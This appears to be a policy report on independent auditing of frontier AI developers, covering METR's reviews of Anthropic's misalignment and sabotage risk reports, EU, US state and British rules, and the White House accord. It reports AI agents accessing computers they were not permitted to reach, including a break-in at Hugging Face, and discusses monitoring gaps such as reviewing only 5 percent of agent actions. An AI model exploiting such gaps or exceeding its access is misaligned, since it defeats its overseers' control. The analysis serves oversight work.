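| 4, very high | Continuous, several million dollars a year | As level 3, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and inspections at short notice | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

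A developer might claim that every model passes its safety tests before employees may use it. At level 1, an auditor would read the policy, test the model the developer provides, and largely accept the developer's word about the rest. At level 2, the auditor would rerun some of the safety tests, compare the dates of the original tests with the day employees first used each model, and ask engineers whether anyone had ever skipped the procedure.

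A developer could still defeat this by leaving a model off the list. At level 3, the auditor would compare the list with the developer's records of computing use, since a large training run that matches no listed model would need an explanation. At level 4, the auditor would assume those records might also be false and check them against evidence from the chips.

The paper acknowledges that level 1 work would not count as an audit under some other industries' standards. In January it projected that level 2 would become practical in early to mid-2026, and that levels 3 and 4 might become practical in 2027 if investment in the necessary tools began soon.

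The independence rules get stricter at each level. Level 1 requires little beyond disclosure of conflicts of interest. Level 2 adds waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, disclosed terms of engagement, and enough sources of income that the auditor does not rely on one client. Level 3 is the first to require that someone other than the developer pay the auditor. Levels 1 and 2, which are feasible soonest, would therefore let developers keep paying their own auditors, although the paper calls for urgent work on other ways to pay. The Gujarat experiment suggests that this schedule is too slow, because its reforms needed no advance in technology.

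If a developer refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors may. This would matter a lot because developers decide what evaluators see, but it would work only if the auditor can publish the conclusion.

The paper's many contributors include employees of METR, AIUC and other organisations that assess AI, so some of them stand to gain if auditing grows. Not all of them endorse every claim in the paper.

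### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic has let METR review several of its own risk assessments. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined the company's argument that two of its models posed a very low, but not negligible, risk of sabotage. METR saw unredacted drafts and agreed with the conclusion. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first level 1 audits.

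The next reviews were more critical. In March 2026, METR (2026) published two reviews of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, one of the original version and one of a revision Anthropic had sent it, with an appendix on the differences. Readers could therefore see what had changed during the review, which a SOC 2 report does not show.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that the same model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic's evidence included a survey about use of the model. METR thought the sample too small and the questions too coarse, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key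 field of research.

The headline "METR agrees" would therefore have been accurate but misleading. An accountant examining the statement "our evidence shows that the risk is very low" would have had to object to it, even if they believed the risk was very low.

### The October 2026 review

In August 2026 Anthropic published a longer report, part of which concerned "misalignment", where an AI system pursues goals that its developer did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) set out the argument in eight claims. According to the report, the models were unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", and the expected harm from misalignment that Anthropic already knew about was low. Severe misalignment that was present in all situations and had gone unnoticed was very unlikely, and if it did exist, Anthropic's safeguards were "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The remaining claims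 covered misalignment that appears only in some situations, misalignment that is deliberately built in, and whether Anthropic had considered the right dangers.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe as of July, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one. They gave much less weight to the company's safeguards or its success in training models to behave well.

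METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods used would detect a higher risk. It accepted something close to Anthropic's first claim but found the evidence for the third too weak. If a model is safe because it could not do much harm unnoticed, that argument has to be made again for every more capable model and will eventually fail, whereas an argument based on proven safeguards might have held for the next release.

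Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR made small changes after the company's comments, but none to its conclusions. Anthropic had left some examples out of the public version of its own report, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers cannot check whether the examples justify that view.

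METR's review seems closest to the lower end of level 1 on the four-level scale, though METR did not grade it and another reader might grade it differently. The internal report gave METR a broader view of the company than a level 1 auditor needs, but a level 1 auditor would also test the system, and this review involved no new tests. It was an expert reading of a document that Anthropic wrote, so METR could find weaknesses in the argument but would probably have missed facts that Anthropic left out.

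### Six evaluators inside the company

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. The company had promised stronger outside assessment the month before, and had also signed the White House accord, in which developers pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Anthropic explained that it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors, but that evaluators could examine this material on the public's behalf.

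*アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news article, reports that a six-person team from METR, a third-party evaluator, received company computers, a place to work and nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic has no veto over publication of the team's risk analysis.

METR published the first results on 5 November. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's "early warning threshold" for AI that speeds up AI research.

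The private version of Anthropic's report helps explain the disagreement. The commentator Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the public version said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement may well have been true, but it concealed how close the estimate was to two, which only someone with the private version could have pointed out.

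The companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows the limits of the new arrangement. METR could publish its overall conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and to state whether its findings depended on the missing material. It added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

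The terms for evaluators varied a good deal within one year:

| Published work | What METR could use | What the companies could do |
|---|---|---|
| METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot on AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | Non-public information from the companies | Withdraw midway or remove non-public facts, but not reject the final text |
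| Review of 20 October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Veto the review or remove any part of it |
| Assessments of 5 November 2026 | The private risk report and extensive other internal data | Remove non-public information, with METR free to disclose that it had done so |

The November work comes much closer to level 2 in access but probably falls short in duration, since level 2 takes months and METR published three weeks after Anthropic announced the arrangement. If the team stays for several years and can examine whatever it chooses, the arrangement could resemble level 3, except that level 3 also requires several auditors and an oversight body that receives their full reports.

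The pilot with four developers had a different advantage, because an evaluator who sees several companies can notice when one lacks a safeguard that the others have. The developers' right to withdraw midway was a weakness, since the company with the worst results would have had the strongest reason to use it. METR (2026) now prefers to assess companies periodically instead of testing each model at release. Periodic assessment suits the risks from internal use, which begin before release.

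### The European code of practice

All these arrangements depended on developers' consent. In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce "systemic risks", such as large-scale cyberattacks. A code of practice published in July 2025 describes one way to comply. Developers may sign it or show by other means that they comply.

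Signatories agree to have qualified, independent outside evaluators test a model for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests, with two exceptions. A developer does not need outside evaluators if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. It also does not need them if it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, but could not appoint anyone qualified. In that case, it must allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

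Both exceptions are understandable. Repeating a full outside evaluation for a slightly smaller version of the same model would waste scarce experts' time, and a developer cannot hire evaluators if none are available. But under the first exception, the developer compares the models itself, so a mistake about the earlier model can carry over to its successors. Under the second, the developer writes the call for evaluators. If it offers a short testing period, strict confidentiality and little access, the best evaluators may not apply, and the search will fail. The EU's AI Office could discourage restrictive terms by asking to see each unsuccessful call.

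Brundage and colleagues find that the code fully covers misuse, unintended behaviour and information security, whereas most developers' own policies, and new laws in California and New York, fully cover only information security. The code requires outside testing of models but not the company-wide audit that Brundage and colleagues propose.

Several research organisations that evaluate AI systems formed the AI Evaluator Forum in late 2025. Its first standard, AEF-1, sets minimum terms for access, independence and transparency in outside evaluations. A shared minimum makes it harder for developers to find an undemanding evaluator, but only if evaluators refuse work that falls below it. Refusing is hard for a small organisation whose reputation depends on seeing new models early.

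### Is it too early to call this auditing?

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, thinks that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. She writes that there is no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Developers report results on alignment tests, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training just taught the models to do well on those tests. The companies' claims are mostly too vague to prove or disprove.

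Cotra therefore wants outside investigators to work more like scientists, who form hypotheses, look for evidence in inventive ways and publish as much of it as they can. Other developers could then copy a safeguard and test whether it works for them. Outside scientists could form their own views, and everyone could judge whether the evaluator had done good work, which buyers of SOC 2 reports often cannot do.

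The accountants' standard, ISAE 3000, supports part of this argument because it requires consistent criteria, and nobody has criteria consistent enough for judging whether a model has hidden goals. If a standards body wrote some now, developers might train their models to meet them, and auditors might stop looking for anything else. Common Criteria laboratories similarly ended up running fixed lists of tests.

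But Cotra's approach depends on publication, and the November assessment showed how far a developer can restrict it. Readers can see from METR's table what evidence is missing, but they can't form their own view of it. When an evaluator has deeper access, more of its evidence is likely to be secret, so the public may have to rely more on its judgement. Someone else then has to be able to check that judgement, such as a second evaluator with the same access or a public body that receives the full report.

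The blogger SE Gyges doubts that METR's judgement deserves such reliance. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff, that it is not independent, and that Anthropic can take away any power it has. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but banks cannot remove those supervisors. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that "some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies", and suggests that accountants with comparable ties would have to step aside.

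Strict rules on such ties would exclude many of the people who can do the work. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 and planned to join METR soon afterwards. Benton (2026) explains in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that the move was a response to competition pushing every developer to invest too little in safety. Someone who has just left a company knows its weak points, but may also have friends there and may have helped design the safeguards under review. A year's waiting period would reduce the conflict but make much of that knowledge out of date. A rule that lets former employees advise on their old company but not sign conclusions about it would preserve more of that knowledge.

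Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators may not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. Besides METR, Anthropic has engaged SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture also has a commercial partnership with Anthropic to help businesses adopt Anthropic's models, so it has more money at stake in the relationship than METR does.

METR's record so far suggests that it does not simply approve what it sees. It criticised Anthropic's evidence in May, and METR's access later increased. The October review was harsher, and Anthropic announced no veto and made no cuts to it. Both times, though, METR agreed that the current risk was low, so Anthropic could tolerate the criticism without changing its plans. The arrangement has not yet been tested by a case in which METR concludes that a model is too dangerous to use and a delay would cost the developer a lot of money.

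Standards can fix the terms of an assessment while its methods are still informal and the science of misalignment is immature. They can require evaluators to disclose who pays them and readers to be told when missing evidence affected a conclusion. They can also bar developers from vetoing a report or withdrawing halfway, and require them to give public reasons for ending an evaluator's access. METR and Anthropic had agreed on some of these terms by November 2026, but only for one evaluator at one company, and Anthropic could decline to renew them.

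## Government rules and pledges on AI auditors, 2019–2026

Anthropic can end METR's access because it granted that access voluntarily. A government could require developers to give outside auditors access, license the auditors, or reward companies that hire them. Researchers and lawmakers have proposed all three since 2019. In September 2026, six American companies promised President Trump that they would use outside auditors. The promise was voluntary, and the companies have until the end of the year to hire the auditors.

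### Private regulators that compete for customers

Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield made an early proposal for private AI regulators in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). A government would decide what results it wants from an industry and license several private organisations to achieve them. Each AI company would have to buy regulatory services from one of these organisations, but could choose which one and switch later.

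Unlike an auditor, a private regulator of this kind also writes the requirements. Hadfield and Clark's *Regulatory Markets* (2023) gives an example from banking, in which the government sets minimums for consumers' access to credit. One private regulator might require banks to report their approval rates every month, while another might send made-up applications through each bank's lending software. If both methods achieve the government's minimums, banks can choose the cheaper one.

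Hadfield and Clark argue that the regulators would compete on cost and efficiency but not on leniency. To get and keep a licence, a regulator would have to show that its approach achieves the outcomes the government sets, so it could not win customers by letting them miss those targets.

This works only if the government can measure the outcome. It can count loan approvals within months. But suppose the companies under one private regulator have a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and those under a laxer one have a 2 percent chance. The laxer regulator still has an 82 percent chance of going ten years without a catastrophe, so the two would probably have identical records for a long time. The government would have to judge their methods instead, which takes the expertise it had hoped to get from the market.

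### Rewarding regulators for what they find

The government also has to decide how to reward private regulators. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) modelled this choice in *Both eyes open* as an evolutionary game with two populations, AI companies and private regulators, which tend to copy whatever has earned others more. Companies can develop their systems safely or cut corners to get ahead of competitors, and regulators can spend more or less on detecting unsafe behaviour. They assume that a single government sets the regulators' incentives and can make every company that deploys an advanced system work with at least one regulator.

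Bova and colleagues warn that paying regulators a bounty for each unsafe company they catch can fail, because companies learn how hard their regulator looks. Companies behave safely under a careful regulator, which then has nobody to catch and earns no bounties. Bova and colleagues instead recommend "vigilant incentives", under which the government rewards a regulator unless it finds that the regulator missed unsafe behaviour it should have detected.

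In a hypothetical case, a careful regulator spends $2 million more per client than a careless one, and its clients behave safely. The careless regulator's clients cut corners, and it catches one in five of them.

| What the government pays per client | Careful regulator's gain | Careless regulator's gain |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million if the regulator catches the client behaving unsafely | −$2 million | $1 million |
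| $5 million unless the government finds a miss, and it finds three-quarters of them | $3 million | $2 million |
| The same, but the government finds only a third of the misses | $3 million | $3.7 million |
| $20 million on the same terms, and the government finds a third of the misses | $18 million | $14.7 million |

Under the bounty, a careless regulator earns more than a careful one. The vigilant incentive reverses this in the second row but not in the third, where the government finds too few of the misses. It works again in the last row, despite the government's weak checks, because higher pay gives a regulator more to lose. Someone other than the regulator still has to find some of the misses, as the independent teams did in the Gujarat experiment.

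The example leaves out fees from clients. If a regulator gets most of its income from the companies it oversees, a client's threat to switch regulators could outweigh the government's reward. The model also assumes there are enough competent regulators. Bova and colleagues ask whether staff might leave AI companies to start regulators. These founders would bring expertise, but also friendships with former colleagues and shares in their former employers.

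*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests addressing that conflict of interest by requiring staff to sell their shares, barring people who recently worked for a frontier developer from the private body's board, or capping by law the proportion of staff with industry experience. A cap seems the most practical for a new field because it leaves room for some people who know how the developers work.

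### Certificates that protect against lawsuits

Unlike Hadfield and Clark's proposal, the 2025 framework lets developers decide whether to take part. Those that do would get some protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. The private bodies would therefore compete with one another and with the ordinary legal system. If all the private bodies became very strict, developers could go without a certificate and face any lawsuits without that protection.

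California considered a similar bargain in SB 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in February 2025. Under the bill, the attorney general would designate private bodies to certify AI models and applications, and could revoke a designation if, for example, a body lost its independence from the industry or its methods became obsolete. A certified developer would get legal protection in lawsuits over personal injury and property damage. The bill stalled that year. Later bills based on the same idea use the term "independent verification organisations" for the private bodies.

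If a certificate only creates a presumption that the developer took reasonable care, an injured person can still win a lawsuit by proving that the developer did not. Full immunity would protect the developer even if the injured person proved that the certifier had tested nothing.

Legal protection gives developers a strong reason to seek a certificate, but it can also make them less careful. Suppose a developer expects its model to cause $50 million in damage and to have to pay for all of it. Safety improvements costing $15 million would prevent 40 percent of the damage and save the developer $20 million, so it makes them. If a certificate halved what the developer had to pay, the same improvements would save it only $10 million, and it would have no financial reason to make them unless the certifier insisted.

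The public would be worse off with a lenient certifier than a strict one, suffering $50 million in damage instead of $30 million and receiving less compensation. The developer chooses the certifier, and either certificate gives it the same protection in court. SB 813 therefore relied heavily on the attorney general to notice lenient certifiers before an accident exposed them.

### Disclosure laws in California and New York

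California passed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. An earlier draft would have required large frontier developers to get an independent audit every year from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote.

Under the law as enacted, a large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks that describes how it uses third parties to assess those risks and the measures against them. When it releases a new frontier model, the developer must also disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. The law sets no minimum for outside assessment, so a developer could apparently comply by stating that it had very little.

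These disclosures still have some legal force. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A developer that falsely claims thorough outside testing therefore risks a penalty. But as in the FTC's case against TRUSTe, a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less.

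New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to amend it along the lines of California's SB 53. Like SB 53, the amended act calls for large developers to describe their use of outside assessors but does not require an audit. It is stricter than SB 53 in that they must report safety incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers. That office could compare developers' descriptions of their evaluators, which might reveal a company that uses none.

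Both laws are less strict about outside examination than New York City's Local Law 144, which requires employers to commission an audit. But whether they apply depends largely on a developer's size and the computing power used to train its models. Outsiders can estimate both much more easily than they can tell whether an employer's software "substantially assists" its decisions, which determines whether Local Law 144 applies.

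### Britain starts with the individual auditor

In September 2025 the British government published a roadmap for third-party AI assurance. It had little to say about which companies should have audits and concentrated on how buyers could recognise a good auditor. It considered three options, which would affect a small firm that tests hiring software in different ways:

- **Certify professionals.** Each tester would have to show that they had the right skills and agree to follow a code of ethics.
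- **Certify processes.** An outside body would approve the firm's method for measuring bias, whoever carried it out.
- **Accredit firms.** A body such as UKAS would assess the whole firm against a standard for the work it does.

The government chose to start with professionals. The other two options, judging processes or firms, require settled methods or standards, and AI auditing has few of either. In its roadmap, the government announced a consortium to develop a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework, and guidance on the information auditors need from companies. It also promised £11 million for research into new assurance methods.

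Certifying professionals addresses a weakness, since the study of factory audits found that better-trained auditors reported more violations. It also gives each auditor something to lose, so an employee whose manager wants a fault left out of a report can reply that signing it would put their certification at risk. But they might lose their job for refusing, and their firm still depends on the company that hired it. The scheme would be much stronger if the certifying body re-examined some reports and could remove auditors for bad work, as accountants' professional bodies can.

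The order of the government's steps is sensible if standards eventually follow, but without them buyers may end up with well-qualified auditors who each measure something different.

### The White House accord

The White House instead asked companies to promise audits before anyone had settled who could perform them. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

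The accord followed a series of incidents in which AI systems got into computers they were not supposed to reach. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four such cases at Anthropic and others at Meta and OpenAI. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives the terms, under which each company must set up four layers of "controls and audits":

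1. Internal controls monitor the capabilities and alignment of models during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They also have to ensure that models do not hack or access systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses the same thing.
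4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and ensures that the company acts on them.

Listed companies organise their financial controls in much the same way, with internal auditors, an outside auditor and an audit committee. US law makes that committee responsible for appointing the outside auditor, so that executives do not choose who examines their accounts. Under the accord, the board committee oversees the auditor and receives its reports, but each company decides who hires the auditor.

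The companies also agreed to meet regularly to write updated safety standards, and acknowledged that it "may make sense to codify these steps" in law over time. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it created no new regulatory requirements. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that the White House announced no way to enforce it.

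### The December deadlines

On 3 December, officials from the administration's AI task force met the companies and agreed on dates. The White House now listed SpaceX instead of xAI, which had become part of SpaceX. The dates below come from The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* and Stan's (2026) *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

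| Deadline | Commitment | What each company can still decide |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Whom to hire, on what terms, and when the work ends |
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | The team's size and powers |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process and timeline for technical controls | When the controls will be fully working |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls | How high to set the minimum |
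| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee review compliance | Whether the committee waits for an audit report |

The board committee may therefore meet a month after the auditor starts, before the auditor has produced anything to read. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, also points out that nobody has defined the "critical areas" that the controls must monitor, and that no penalty is stated for missing a date. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor, which first reported the dates and called the accord "nonbinding".

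The dates are still an improvement, because outsiders can check on 1 January whether a company says it has hired someone. None of the six appears to have named an auditor for this purpose yet. Anthropic might count one of the evaluators it had already engaged, since the accord allows an "auditor or evaluator". The December statement mentions only an auditor, and it is unclear whether the White House meant to drop "evaluator".

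### Controls that work "as intended"

The accord's wording would let a company pass an audit with weak controls. Suppose a developer chooses to have software review 5 percent of what its agents do on internal computers. The auditor confirms that the software reviews 5 percent and alerts the right people. The control is operating as intended, even if an agent could break into another company's network during the unreviewed 95 percent. The developer has in effect written its own control objective, as providers did under SAS 70.

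The minimum standards due in January could fix this, but the companies will write those too. According to Faisal, the companies and the task force will now communicate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. Discussing standards together might help a company with poor controls learn from the others, but it also gives all six a chance to agree on standards they can already meet.

The accord does not specify the period an audit should cover. An auditor could examine three months of records or just check that the monitoring software was running on a single afternoon. The accord also does not require anyone to publish the auditor's report, although it states that the four layers will give customers and the public confidence in the technology. A company could announce that an independent auditor had assessed its controls without disclosing what the auditor concluded.

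"Independent" is also undefined. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatures, had offered a definition on 18 September, eleven days before the signing. It says frontier developers should not own or govern an evaluator, give it other significant business, or make its payment depend on its findings. Accenture, which is both an evaluator and a commercial partner of Anthropic, might fail the condition on other business.

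An audit firm on a fixed fee could meet all three conditions and still worry about losing the client next year. The letter partly addresses this by asking each developer to give several evaluation organisations access and let them say where they disagree. A developer would find it harder to benefit from a lenient evaluator if a stricter one examined the same models and could publish its own view.

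### What the auditors want

Two executives of audit firms criticised the accord in November. One was Avani Desai, chief executive of Schellman, which audits companies under ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not specify who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. An audit firm might accept a narrow scope or examine controls it had helped to design, and a customer could easily read its favourable report as an endorsement of the whole system.

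Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of business relationships, published methods, and independent review of assessors' work. Reports should state their scope, limits and main findings. Desai also says requirements should stay affordable for smaller developers, and admits that neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals are automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system.

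Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, another audit firm, makes a more openly commercial argument in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026). He says a credible market would protect the public and also stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Both firms would gain from rules that keep out cheaper competitors, and Desai's suggestion of accreditation would favour firms that already have it. Still, the market for cheap SOC 2 reports suggests that their complaint is well founded.

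### The case for leaving the terms open

Governments have good reason not to define everything at the start. Krywko observes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. A list of required tests written in September could have been out of date by December.

A strict definition of "auditor" could also have excluded suitable auditors. Existing qualifications mostly cover accounting, information security and management systems. If the accord had required a licence or accreditation in one of those fields, METR might have been ineligible, even though it knows much more than most accountants about whether a model can deceive its developer. Requiring research experience with frontier models would have excluded most firms with established rules on independence.

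Writing the rules first can take years, as it has with the EU's late standards for high-risk AI. Companies that hire auditors now can find out which kinds of access and evidence are useful before a standard is set. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told reporters that the accord was "a start" and not the only thing the companies would ever do.

Trump gave a simpler reason, saying that frontier models were complex and "very hard" for outsiders to examine. The administration also generally prefers working with AI companies to regulating them, a position the vice president praised on the day of the signing (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

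These arguments apply to the choice of tests and qualifications but are much weaker for the other gaps. A government doesn't need a better understanding of neural networks to require a company to name its auditor, disclose what else it buys from that firm, and publish the audit's conclusion by a set date.

If Congress or the companies intend to tighten the terms later, they should probably set a date for it. Audit firms will invest in whatever methods the first contracts reward, and developers will point to those contracts as normal practice. A review after the first round of audits, conducted by people with access to the reports, would make it easier to keep what worked.

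### Who picks, who checks and who loses

The designs differ most in what happens after a bad audit:

| Design | Who picks the auditor | Who checks the auditor | Who loses if the audit is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory markets | The AI company, from a list of licensed regulators | The government, by measuring outcomes | The regulator may lose its licence, and under vigilant incentives its reward |
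| SB 813 | The developer, from designated bodies | The attorney general | Injured people, whose lawsuits become harder to win, and perhaps the body, which may lose its designation |
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | The developer, if it uses one | Nobody in particular, though the state can penalise the developer's false statements | Mainly the public, and the developer if someone sues |
| British roadmap | The company audited | The body that certifies professionals, if it reviews their work | The individual auditor may lose certification |
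| White House accord | The company audited | The company's board committee oversees the auditor, but no outside body does | Mainly the public, and the company if someone sues |

All five let the company choose. Regulatory markets come closest to offsetting this, because the government could take away all of a lenient regulator's business. But they need a new law and a government able to judge the results.

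The accord relies on directors to supervise the auditor, and directors have a duty to the company's shareholders. A board committee has good reason to want early warning of an accident that could ruin the company, but less reason to worry about harm the company would not have to pay for. Directors may also have little power over a dominant founder. Zuckerberg, for example, holds a majority of the votes at Meta and can decide who sits on its board.

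The FTC could provide some outside enforcement, as it did with TRUSTe, if a company announced an independent audit that never took place. Trump named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, but Duball noted that he left out the FTC.

Courts may end up judging some of these audits anyway. OpenAI already faces a class action over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic has warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". A developer in such a case could present a favourable audit as evidence of reasonable care, so it has a reason to want one even where no law promises protection in return. Opposing lawyers would have an equally strong reason to ask who chose the auditor and what was tested.
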